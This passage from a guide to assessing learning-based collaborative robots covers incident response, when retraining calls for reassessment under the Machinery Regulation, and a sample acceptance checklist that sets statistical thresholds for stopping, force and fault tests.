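After an injury or a serious near miss, staff should stop the robot, save the log and turn off learning, so that investigators can examine the policy that caused the incident. If other robots run the same policy, the site should stop them too, because they would probably fail in the same situation. The site should then inform the manufacturer, which may know of similar cases elsewhere, and any authority that national law requires it to notify. Investigators should recreate the incident in simulation and add it to the tests that every later policy must pass.

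#### When retraining needs a new assessment

The Machinery Regulation requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A manufacturer that planned for retraining could therefore install a rougher policy without meeting the definition. The machine must still be safe, but sites need their own, stricter rule for when to reassess it.

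| Change | What to repeat before people work near the robot |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy with the same task, equipment and limits | Simulation, deliberate search, past incidents and a short trial with people |
| New tool, new object or higher speed | The risk assessment, force measurements and all tests of the policy |
| Retrained perception network that affects a safety limit | The whole assessment of that safety function, with an outside body where the law requires it |
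| Change to the shield or its limits | The proof, the reliability calculation and the stopping tests |
| Learning that continues during work | The same tests as for a retrained policy, for each saved version before it goes into use |

Old evidence remains valid if it doesn't depend on what has changed. Braking tests still count after someone retrains the policy, but the trials with people don't. The last row means that a robot may collect experience all day but should run a fixed policy until the next version has passed its tests. A site that wants continuous updates near people must rely entirely on protection that works with any policy.

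### A sample acceptance checklist

This checklist covers a robot like the one in the handover study, at a bench where 20 people each make 50 handovers a day. Several rows use 59 repetitions because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. If all 59 succeed, the failure rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the longest of 59 stops is longer than at least 95% of all stops under the same conditions.

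| Check | Threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Every hazard has a limit, a way to measure it and a person responsible | Any gap leaves a hazard without protection |
| Reliability of the protective stop and speed limit | Performance level d | Serious injury is possible and exposure is frequent, but people can usually pull away |
| Stopping distance at full speed and load | Longest of 59 stops is at most 90% of the distance the shield assumes | The remaining 10% allows for brake wear and is a judgement |
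| Force on a measuring device | At most 50 N in 59 contacts with each object | The study's own limit, which is stricter than the specification's limit for a hand |
| Staged faults, such as a frozen camera | Safe stop in all 59 trials of each fault | Rules out a failure rate above 5%, and automated tests make the number affordable |
| Simulation with the worst expected delay, friction and braking | No violation in 30,000 handovers | Keeps the rate below 0.01% in the simulator |
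| Deliberate search | Finds every planted fault and leaves no violation unexplained | A search that misses known faults is not evidence of safety |
| Trials with people | No force above 50 N when 60 people do five handovers each | Keeps the rate below 1% of handovers if they are independent, and below 5% of people if they aren't |
| Shield interventions | At most 20 per 1,000 handovers | Allows each person an average of one abrupt stop a day |
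| Stopping the robot | Everyone at the bench can do it without help or permission | The nervous telephone calls at ENEOS |

The trials with people come after the first seven checks, so that faults such as a weak brake are found before volunteers are exposed to them. These trials can't rule out several violations a day, so they serve to reveal surprises and discomfort. Protection from injury has to rest on the reliability, stopping, force and fault tests. If the robot fails one of those, a perfect record with volunteers doesn't justify approving it.
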